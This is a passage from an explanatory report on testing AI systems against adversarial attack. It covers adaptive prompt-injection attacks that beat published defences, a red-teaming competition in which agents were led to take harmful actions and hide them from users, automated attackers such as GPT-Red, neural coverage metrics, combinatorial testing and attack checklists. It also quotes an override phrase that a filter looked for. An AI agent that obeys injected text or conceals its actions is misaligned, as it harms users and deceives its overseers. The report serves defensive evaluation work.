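| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
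| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark. The later tests used the same models and defences, but the attacker could learn from failed attempts.

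The researchers set no tight limit on the attackers' computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each case, or 160 attempts. The evolutionary search received the filters' confidence scores as well as their decisions. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

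The special characters in Roy and colleagues' CVs come from spotlighting. Their figure of below 6% therefore shows only how the models handled a few prepared texts, and a persistent attacker would probably do better. The 95% figure can't be applied to hiring, because the tasks and models were different and a real applicant may get only one try and no score. But an applicant can practise on a similar system. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, is free to download, and someone who sells CV-writing services could spend a weekend attacking a copy.

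As with images, testing updates against a fixed set of attacks takes little effort, and a system that fails needs no further testing. If the system passes, the provider needs to run at least one adaptive attack and state the number of attempts and the feedback in the report.

### A public competition to attack agents

Attacks on AI agents can do more harm because agents act on what they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

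In each scenario, an agent was doing a normal task, such as sorting a user's email, fixing a bug or handling bookings on a website. The participant controlled part of one thing the agent would read. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. In one example, the agent marked an email about a critical contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

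Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. These rates look low partly because they count all attempts, including experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Participants found at least one working attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, using about 12,000 attempts, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, using about 19,600. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise the 0.5% rate even though a patient attacker could succeed in about a third of the scenarios.

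Requiring concealment lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but often revealed this in its reply. More resistant models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in between 1% and 3% of attempts. Users are better off knowing what an agent has done, but knowing doesn't undo harm such as the deletion of a folder.

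The attackers could also read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The competition did not cover attacks spread over several exchanges, which might work better. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The organisers tested the models in simulated tasks, so the rates do not reflect the effect of permission limits or human approval in a real product.

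The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that have beaten strong models are therefore far more useful to a tester who wants a stock of ready-made attacks. Of the whole collection, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is an improvement, although nobody had tailored the attacks to the newer model.

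*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that covered 22 models and both direct and indirect attacks. Gray Swan now repeats the competition on indirect attacks with new scenarios, and held its latest round in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. Repeating the competition makes sense because developers can train on old attacks, but it also means that results should always include the date of the round.

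### Human and automated attackers

In late 2025, people were still better attackers than automated search. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with many people, but a real system may also face many attackers.

By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had trained an attacker called GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red played against several defending models that were training at the same time. It earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. If they hadn't had to finish the task, they could have earned the reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders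 improved, the old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition that were not in its training. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model roughly matched the human participants with a single attempt at each attack, and did better when it could try its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans or GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and GPT-Red's success depended on querying the target repeatedly. Still, a provider can no longer justify weak automated tests by saying that only human experts find the serious problems.

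OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model against prompt injection. This resembles the adversarial training that Mądry's team used for images, where the attacks also adapted during training. Training this way should work better than using a fixed list of attacks. But a model trained against GPT-Red may be better at resisting GPT-Red's attacks than other attacks, so an evaluator should use a different attacker for the final test.

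*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that researchers give to human and automated attackers. People can use judgement to turn knowledge of a situation into a plan of attack, which is still harder for software. AI agents need detailed instructions but can work on any interface. For instance, a recruiter who knows that managers often ask for exceptions for internal candidates might suggest a forged exception as a theme, and software could then write and test a thousand versions of it.

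### What a successful injection can do

Two versions of the CV screener could use the same model but differ in what they can do. One can only return a grade, while the other is an agent that can also search the applicant database, send emails and book interviews. A test of the model alone would give both products the same result, and hidden instructions might succeed equally often in both. In the first version, a successful attack leads to an undeserved interview, but in the second it could send other applicants' personal data to a stranger.

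Testing the second version means attacking the whole application. *GreyZone* separates three things that a tester should write down: the violation to cause, the places where an attacker can insert text, and the text itself. For the recruitment agent, these places include the CV, a portfolio website that the agent opens, and old emails it retrieves. The tester should judge success by what the agent's tools did, because its reply may look normal even when the attack worked. If the goal was to leak data, for example, the tester should check whether an email was sent.

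What a test finds depends on the setting as well as the tools. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent that lost money at the *Wall Street Journal* did much better in Anthropic's own offices. A test there would have missed the weakness.

Even if adaptive attacks can fool any language model, developers can limit what a fooled model can do, in line with NIST's advice on prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. In the recruitment agent, the model that reads CVs could have no tools and return only a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary software would then send any email, and only to the address on the application. If the software enforced those limits correctly, an applicant who fooled the model every time still could not reach another person's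 data.

This argument is strong for many kinds of harm, and it is a good reason not to judge an agent by its model's attack success rate alone. It is weaker where the agent's job requires the same kind of action that causes the harm. An agent that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read. A screening model has to be able to grade candidates, so taking away its other tools does not stop it from giving an undeserved grade.

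Some design changes can reduce that problem too. If the screener reads an image of the page instead of the text in the file, it won't see white-on-white passages. If the model only reports which qualifications it found, and ordinary code compares them with the requirements, a false notice that the employer has relaxed the requirements can influence much less of the decision. Neither change would catch an invented job described in visible text, which is a matter for reference checks.

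Permissions can also protect the system from its own users. In Roy and colleagues' tests, users without the necessary authority asked models to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule, and about 1% of the time when it also stated who could make exceptions and marked which words came from the user. Software that refuses to record an exception from an unauthorised account would not depend on the model's judgement. The tester would then have to attack the login and permission checks, a task well suited to conventional penetration testing.

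## Measuring coverage inside the model

A tester who has run thousands of failed attacks needs to know whether the model is resistant or the attacks were all much alike. Testers of ordinary software partly solve this problem by measuring coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have used. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that at least one test has run. Branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, so a rule that refuses incomes below €20,000 needs a test on each side of the limit. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for two classes of critical software. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but a line that no test has run could contain any mistake.

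Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network. The code multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, running the same instructions for nearly every input. The network's learned behavior is in the weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15. A single honest loan application could run every line of code in a lender's neural network without testing whether anyone can cheat it.

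### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines the numbers it receives into one output, called its activation. They reasoned that different neurons respond to different features of the input, so a set of tests that leaves many neurons inactive has probably missed much of what the network learned.

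ETSI's 2024 report on security testing, TR 104 066, collects this measure and several later ones. They are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, whose activations both ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and a tester runs three inputs:

| Test input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.55 | 1.2 |

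In the formulas below, *φ(x, n)* is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, *T* is the set of test inputs and *N* is the number of neurons.

*Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold *t* in at least one test:

(number of neurons with *φ(x, n)* > *t* for some *x* in *T*) / *N*

With a threshold of 0.5, both neurons count and coverage is 100%. With a threshold of 0.75, only B counts and coverage is 50%.

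*k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

(sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × *N*)

With five sections each, A's values of 0.05 and 0.1 fall in the first section and 0.55 falls in the third, so the tests cover two of A's sections. B's values of 0.3 and 0.9 cover two of B's sections, and 1.2 lies outside the range. In total, the tests cover 4 of the 10 sections, or 40%.

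*Neuron boundary coverage* looks only outside the training range. If *U* is the number of neurons that some test pushes above their training maximum, and *L* the number that some test pushes below their minimum, it equals

(*U* + *L*) / 2*N*

Only B's value of 1.2 counts here, so coverage is 1 out of 4, or 25%. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, leaves out the lower end and equals *U* / *N*, or 50%.

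*Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer in at least one test:

(number of neurons in the top *k* of their layer for some *x* in *T*) / *N*

For *k* = 1, B is the most active neuron all three times, so coverage is 50%. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of most active neurons across the layers, and here there is only one.

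All of these except the last treat each neuron separately, which is a weakness, as Pei and colleagues' own illustration shows. They imagine a network that has one neuron for detecting noses and another for detecting the colour red, and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Ordinary tests would rarely include a clown, and neuron coverage could reach 100% without one, because a photograph of a pale nose and another of a red car would activate both neurons.

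### How surprising an input is

The last measure in ETSI's list, *surprise adequacy*, comes from a 2019 paper by Kim, Feldt and Yoo. It compares the whole list of activations that an input produces, its activation trace, with the traces of the training data. The likelihood-based version is

LSA(*x*) = −log *f(x)*

where *f* estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the trace of *x*. The fewer similar traces there are, the higher the score. Estimating this density takes a lot of computation, so testers usually restrict it to one layer and drop neurons whose activations hardly vary.

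The distance-based version is cheaper:

DSA(*x*) = *a* / *b*

Here *a* is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class that the model predicts, and *b* is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.5 and the input is well within its predicted class. If *a* is 6 and *b* is still 4, the score is 1.5 and the input barely resembles the training examples in its predicted class.

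A tester can divide the surprise scores into bands and check that the tests include some from each. A high score alone doesn't make a test good, because an image of random static would also score high. A lender may not be able to use any of these measures, because decision trees and logistic regression have no hidden neurons to count.

### An error in the printed formula

ETSI's formula for neuron coverage differs from the one above. Both the formula and ETSI's explanation of it count a neuron only if its activation exceeds the threshold "for all" test inputs. In the example, neither neuron exceeds 0.5 in all three tests, so coverage would be 0% instead of 100%. Under this definition, adding a test could lower coverage but never raise it.

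The error goes back to the *DeepXplore* paper, whose formula contains the same "for all" symbol. But Pei and colleagues must have calculated something else, because in their experiments they count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold for "at least one input". Ten images from a set of handwritten digits covered 25.7% of the neurons in one network, and the full set of 10,000 covered 83.6%. Adding images could not have raised the figure if every image had to activate the neuron. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also interprets the measure as requiring each neuron to be activated by at least one test.

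ETSI's formulas for k-multisection and boundary coverage correctly count a range of neuron outputs as covered once a single test input produces a value in it. But a provider that programmed ETSI's neuron coverage formula as printed would get a figure that tends to fall as testing becomes more thorough. An assessor who receives a neuron coverage figure should ask whether the provider used the printed formula or a corrected one.

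### Using coverage to guide the search

Coverage can also help to generate tests. Coverage-guided fuzzing is a form of fuzz testing that uses coverage to choose which inputs to develop further. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the method to neural networks. A typical version works like this:

1. Put some ordinary inputs in a queue.
2. Take one and make several altered copies, for instance by adding noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym.
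3. Run the copies through the network and record the activations.
4. Save any copy that makes the network fail.
5. If another copy reaches activity that no earlier input reached, add it to the queue.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Coverage criteria differ in what they count as new activity. One can count a neuron crossing its threshold for the first time. *TensorFuzz* instead compares an input's activations with those of earlier inputs and counts them as new if the nearest are more than a set distance away.

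Coverage-guided testing works well on ordinary software because a fault often lies behind several checks. Code coverage shows when an input has passed the first check, so testers know to keep it even if nothing has crashed yet. This signal is less necessary for neural networks because a gradient attack such as PGD already tracks its progress through the loss, which relates directly to the wrong answer the attacker wants. New activity inside the network may be unrelated to that answer.

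### The case for coverage

Pei and colleagues combined the two signals. Their program, also called DeepXplore, takes several networks that do the same job and alters an input until one of them disagrees with the rest. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no test has activated so far. It searches for the input that maximises

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − *λ₁* × (one network's confidence in it) + *λ₂* × (the inactive neuron's activation)

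where *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the weight of each aim. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. In one of them, slightly darkening a photograph of a road made a steering network turn right into a guardrail instead of left. On average, the program also covered about a third more neurons than the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

That is good evidence that the program finds errors, but not that neuron coverage helped it do so. Pei and colleagues tested this by running the program on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In three runs, the term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that this loss is acceptable because the inputs found with the term were more diverse, and many disagreements can share a single cause. But they measured diversity as the average distance between the altered images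 and their originals. A larger average distance shows that the program made larger changes, not that it found more kinds of fault.

DeepGauge introduced the k-multisection, boundary and top-k criteria. Ma and colleagues applied them to five networks and two image datasets. They found that ordinary test images mostly kept neurons within their training ranges, and that adversarial examples from four standard attacks raised coverage. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

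Adding inputs to a test set can never lower any of these coverage figures, and often raises them. To show that coverage responds to errors, a researcher therefore has to compare adversarial examples with an equal number of harmless new inputs.

### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks from four families, attacked each with FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, and retrained each network three times, adding the examples from one attack each time. They then measured coverage on the ordinary test images and compared it with measures of robustness. The work took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

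One robustness measure was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input can change before the network's answer changes. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, measured by Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of network pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage had the lower robustness score in roughly 65% of pairs. The correlation is weak, but it would have to be positive for higher coverage to be evidence of security. Of the other coverage criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with the score, and it did so weakly and on only one of the two image collections.

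Dong and colleagues also asked whether attacked images that added more coverage led to greater improvements after retraining. For almost every criterion, they found no correlation. The exception was top-k coverage on one image collection, where the correlation was negative. They suggest that the criteria may be so easy to satisfy that they can't separate robust networks from weak ones. They also point out that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, can produce a substantially different network.

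The first result is weaker evidence against coverage than it appears, because it compares different networks on the same test images, whereas a provider usually wants to compare different sets of tests on one network. A network's design can affect coverage for reasons unrelated to security, and correlations in the GoogLeNet family were often the opposite of those in other families. The retraining result is more relevant because it concerns what the extra tests achieved.

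In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether raising neuron coverage was a meaningful goal for generating tests. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) repeats the doubt and adds that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective. The fall in disagreements in the DeepXplore experiment also supports this doubt.

### Language models

Most of this research used image classifiers. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. The study started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak prompts. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.2% and the jailbreaks by 15.2%.

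Neuron coverage was therefore useful for distinguishing new material from repetition, but it is less clear that it detected anything about attacks. Jailbreak prompts often contain strange instructions and role-play, and unusual text may activate unusual neurons whether or not the attack succeeds. The largest rise, 24.1%, was in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. Top-k patterns did not distinguish new material from repetition. Paraphrases and jailbreaks both added about 33%, because nearly every new text produced a new pattern.

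Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared altered texts that made a model's answer wrong with altered texts that left it unchanged, which the earlier work had not done. They started with 5,000 texts that the model had classified correctly and made similar changes to letters and words for both groups. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect on the answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

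Harmless and harmful copies raised coverage by almost the same amount. In GPT-style models, the harmless copies raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. Across all criteria and model types, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are far too small for a tester to identify which inputs expose a weakness. This is the strongest evidence against using coverage to detect errors, because the comparison holds the number of inputs and the kind of alteration roughly constant.

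The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of tests. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, Ren and colleagues' ordinary texts covered 100% of neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% at 0.75. For Llama-2, coverage fell from 96.6% to 37.1%. A provider could therefore raise or lower its reported coverage by changing the threshold, unless it had fixed the threshold in advance, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for test metrics. The definition of a neuron also varies between studies. Ren and colleagues averaged activations over all the words of a text, while Zhou and colleagues used activations at the last token of the question.

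The amount of data required is another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal activations for 8,000 queries. They judged k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and surprise measures impractical because these need activations from the model's training data. Ren and colleagues did calculate k-multisection and boundary coverage for models they had trained further on particular tasks. A recruitment company could similarly measure each neuron's range on its own CVs, but it would need access to the model's internals. Companies that build on someone else's model often lack that access.

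### Choosing and ordering tests

Coverage may still help a tester choose varied inputs. Ren and colleagues compared a broad collection of texts with collections made by slightly altering a small part of it. On classification tasks, the criteria ranked these collections by variety as expected in 26 of 33 cases. They also detected a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. If a recruitment company had generated 10,000 attack CVs but had staff to review only 500, it could use coverage to avoid choosing near-copies. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using coverage to remove redundant tests and run the riskiest ones first.

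Using coverage inside the model to choose varied tests is more modest than using it to measure security, and the evidence for it is better. But a tester can often get variety more easily. If the CVs are already labelled by job, attack type and where the attacker inserted the text, the tester can count the labels without access to the model.

Coverage also gave some help in generating tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 altered texts with each of several methods and counted those that changed a classifier's answer:

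| Method | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference, but the combination found 29% more successful attacks than random changes did, and took about four and a half minutes. That gain is worthwhile if the alternative is random fuzzing. The comparison gave each method the same number of inputs rather than the same amount of time, so random fuzzing could have tried more texts in the extra minutes. Random changes are also a weak baseline, because a provider that can read a model's activations can often calculate its gradients too, and would probably do better using the time for a directed attack.

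ETSI cites Dong and colleagues when it warns that these criteria are insufficient for making a network more robust and "should not be used solely". For deciding when to stop testing, it suggests instead measuring robustness directly, against a target the tester sets beforehand. A provider could follow this advice by using coverage to choose varied starting inputs, attacking the model from each one, and deciding whether to stop based on how many attacks succeed.

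## Measuring coverage of inputs, attack types and regions

A tester can also measure coverage without looking inside the model, for example by counting the combinations of conditions or types of attack tried, or the inputs around which a proof shows that no attack can succeed. Each result is a percentage of a total that the tester usually chooses, so the total matters as much as the percentage.

### Combinations of conditions

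Suppose a provider wants to know how a CV screener reacts to injected text under ten conditions, each of which is either true (1) or false (0):

- A: the text is hidden
- B: it comes at the start of the CV, not the end
- C: it is an instruction, not a false claim
- D: the CV is in English
- E: the file is a PDF
- F: the CV is longer than two pages
- G: the candidate lacks a required qualification
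- H: the job is a senior one
- I: the CV includes a photograph
- J: a cover letter comes with it

Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of values instead. There are 45 pairs of factors, and each pair can take four values (both true, both false, or one of each), which makes 180 value pairs. Six tests cover them all:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
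|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that *N* tests can cover every pair of values for at most (*N* − 1 choose ⌈*N*/2⌉) yes-or-no factors, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Five tests are enough for only four factors, six for 10, seven for 15 and eight for 35. Factors with more values need more tests. For example, two factors with five values each need 25.

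Researchers at NIST developed ways to measure the same thing in existing tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, give an example with four yes-or-no factors and the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The tests include 19 of the 24 possible value pairs, so coverage is 79%. But only two of the six pairs of factors appear with all four of their values, so by a stricter measure coverage is 33%. Both figures are pairwise coverage, so anyone reporting one has to state which measure they used. The first measure also starts high, since any single test of yes-or-no factors covers 25% of the value pairs.

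Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss larger combinations. None of the six tests above includes a hidden instruction at the end of a CV (A and C true, B false), although this is an obvious thing for an applicant to try. The ten factors have 960 combinations of three values, and six tests can include at most 720. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. That assumption has worked well for accidental faults in ordinary software, but it is riskier for attacks because an attacker can keep adding conditions until something works.

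On a NIST web page with the same title as their report, Kuhn and colleagues say that testers can be confident software works correctly for the combinations in passing tests. This claim is too strong for a language model. If the screener ignores one hidden instruction, the tester has learned only how it handles that wording, and an attacker can write thousands of others.

### When the factors are badly chosen

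In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a set of tests with full pairwise coverage can miss. They gave 1,500 questions about photographs to four models that accept both images and text. They degraded the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for each question, so they could check what any smaller selection would have found.

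The analysis focused on questions that a model still answered correctly when only the photograph or only the text had changed. The two Qwen models answered 29% and 26% of these questions incorrectly under at least one combination of changes. Sets of 25 combinations that covered every pair of values found, on average, 51% to 57% of the affected questions, depending on the model. Trying the strongest changes first found 61% to 68% with the same number of queries. An order learned from the failures of the other three models found 66% to 80%.

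These sets had full pairwise coverage only because of how the researchers defined the factors. They treated the type and strength of each change as separate factors, which gave four factors and a minimum of 25 tests. If they had instead used two factors with 20 values each, one for changes to the photograph and one for changes to the question, full pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations. A provider could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage under either definition.

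Some of the missed failures may have depended on which letters the typing errors changed, which the tests did not treat as a factor. Those letters differed between strengths, so a weak change could damage an important word that a strong one left intact. Chance explains little of the gap, since about 90% of the Qwen failures recurred when the researchers ran them again. The percentages don't carry over to deliberate attacks on a commercial product, because the changes imitated accidents and the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

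*Input Space Coverage* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to check for missing factors in tests of ordinary software, by relating coverage of the inputs to coverage of the code. If the tests cover every combination and some code still hasn't run, the tester has probably left out a factor. This check doesn't work for a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. The threat model is a better place to look for missing factors, because it lists what the attacker can change.

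Another weakness of dividing inputs into a few categories, according to a criticism reported in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), is that it creates a space with many adversarial inputs and few natural ones. The paper's experiments on handwritten digits address a different criticism, and found that coverage did correlate with errors on natural inputs. This supports using combinations to test for accidents, but it does not answer the criticism about adversarial inputs.

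Testers normally remove impossible combinations from the denominator, although Serra and colleagues note that this makes finding the smallest set of tests much harder. Testers should remove only combinations that the software rejects, because an attacker may submit one that no honest user would. For example, a lender might exclude applications that state no income and a large monthly loan payment, and never discover that its model approves them.

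For adversarial testing, a row in a table like the one above works best as a starting point. The tester sets up the conditions in the row and then runs an adaptive attack under them, rather than trying only one prepared input.

### Attack lists as checklists

Testers can also measure coverage as a share of the attacks on a public list. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (the attacker's goal at each stage) and techniques (how the attacker pursues it). The software-security organisation OWASP (2026) publishes a shorter list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and links its entries to ATLAS. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than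 it needs). The other seven, in order, are supply chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (letting users run up excessive use or cost), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings used to look up text, and unsafe handling of the model's output.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends turning each entry into starting prompts, ways of varying them, and criteria for failure. For a recruitment agent, part of the plan might look like this:

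| OWASP category | ATLAS technique | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Put instructions in CVs, then rephrase, translate and disguise them | A candidate's grade rises |
| Sensitive information disclosure | AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage | Have a CV ask for details of other applicants | Another applicant's data leaves the system |
| Data and model poisoning | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | Plant altered records in a copy of the training data and retrain | The planted behaviour appears |

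Some toolkits come with such a mapping. *BlackIce* (2025), a collection of red-teaming tools, links its capabilities to ATLAS technique numbers, so a tester can see which attacks the collection has no tool for.

Listing attack categories in a table is a good way to find omissions, because the provider must add a test for each empty row or explain why the attack is irrelevant. A filled row proves much less. Coverage is usually measured as the share of listed categories with at least one test, so ten weak tests could score 100% on a list of ten categories.

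Testing an attack type with only a few prompts can miss a weak defence. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simulated chatbots, including one whose only defence was a filter that looked for eight known attack patterns, such as "ignore previous". Six prompt-injection tests found no weakness in it, so a provider that stopped there would have marked prompt injection as covered. But the filter blocked only 4 of a larger set of 20 injection prompts, and only 5 of 100 when a language model rephrased each of those 20 in five ways.

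Another simulated chatbot had no filter, only limits on its use, including a cap of five requests per second. The six tests also produced no findings for this chatbot, because the scanner sent requests so quickly that the cap cut them off before the attacks could work. At a slower rate, the chatbot blocked none of the 20 prompts. A tester should therefore check that each attack reached the model before recording a pass.

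One person ran this small study, and most of its targets were simple stand-ins that repeated their input, so the exact percentages mean little for real products. But the two ways of earning a false tick could easily occur in a real product.

The lists also change. According to the vendor Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS had 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in November. A plan that covered 60 of the original 66 would have dropped from 91% coverage to 71% in a month without any change to the tests. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. OWASP's numbering changes too. Excessive agency was sixth in 2025 and is now third, while unbounded consumption has moved from tenth to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited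 Incidents*. "OWASP risk 6: tested" could therefore refer to either risk, so a report should name the category and the edition.

OWASP ranks its top ten risks using expert judgement as well as incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies' efforts to stop it, which keep successful attacks out of the public record. That is plausible, but a provider still has to rank the risks for its own system. For a CV screener, supply chain risks may matter less than false work experience, which has no entry of its own on the list.

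### Filling a grid with attacks

An automated search for the single most effective attack tends to keep finding versions of the same one. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as repeatedly selecting one effective "attack family". A diversity archive prevents this by making attacks compete only with others of the same kind.

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, does this for language models. It uses a grid with, for example, risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the loop:

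1. Pick a prompt from the archive, and pick the cell that the next prompt should fill.
2. Rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's risk and style.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model.
4. Ask another language model to judge whether the new prompt worked better than the one already in the cell.
5. Keep the winner and start again.

For the recruitment agent, the risks could be an undeserved grade, a data leak, an unauthorised email and a deleted record. The attack styles could be a direct order, a false notice, role-play, a foreign language and a technical-looking message, which makes 20 cells. The best role-play attack for raising a grade stays in its cell even if false notices work better, and it might still work after the developer has blocked false notices.

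Coverage can mean the share of cells in the grid that contain any attack, which measures how widely the tester searched, or the share that contain a successful attack, which measures how much of the grid the system fails on. If a report gives "90% archive coverage" without defining it, the figure could reflect a broad search or a system that fails on most of the grid. A cell may lack a successful attack because the system resists that kind of attack or because the search was too short. The number of attempts per cell helps distinguish these two explanations.

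The quality of the attacks also depends on the program that writes them. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) criticises Rainbow Teaming for improving only the prompts and never training that program. The grid also limits what the search can find. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) used five kinds of textual change at five sizes to attack models that grade the steps of an argument. It concludes that its coverage figure applies only to those 25 cells, not to all possible failures. A grid can be full and still miss attacks spread over several conversations if nobody thought to include that style.

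### Hidden triggers

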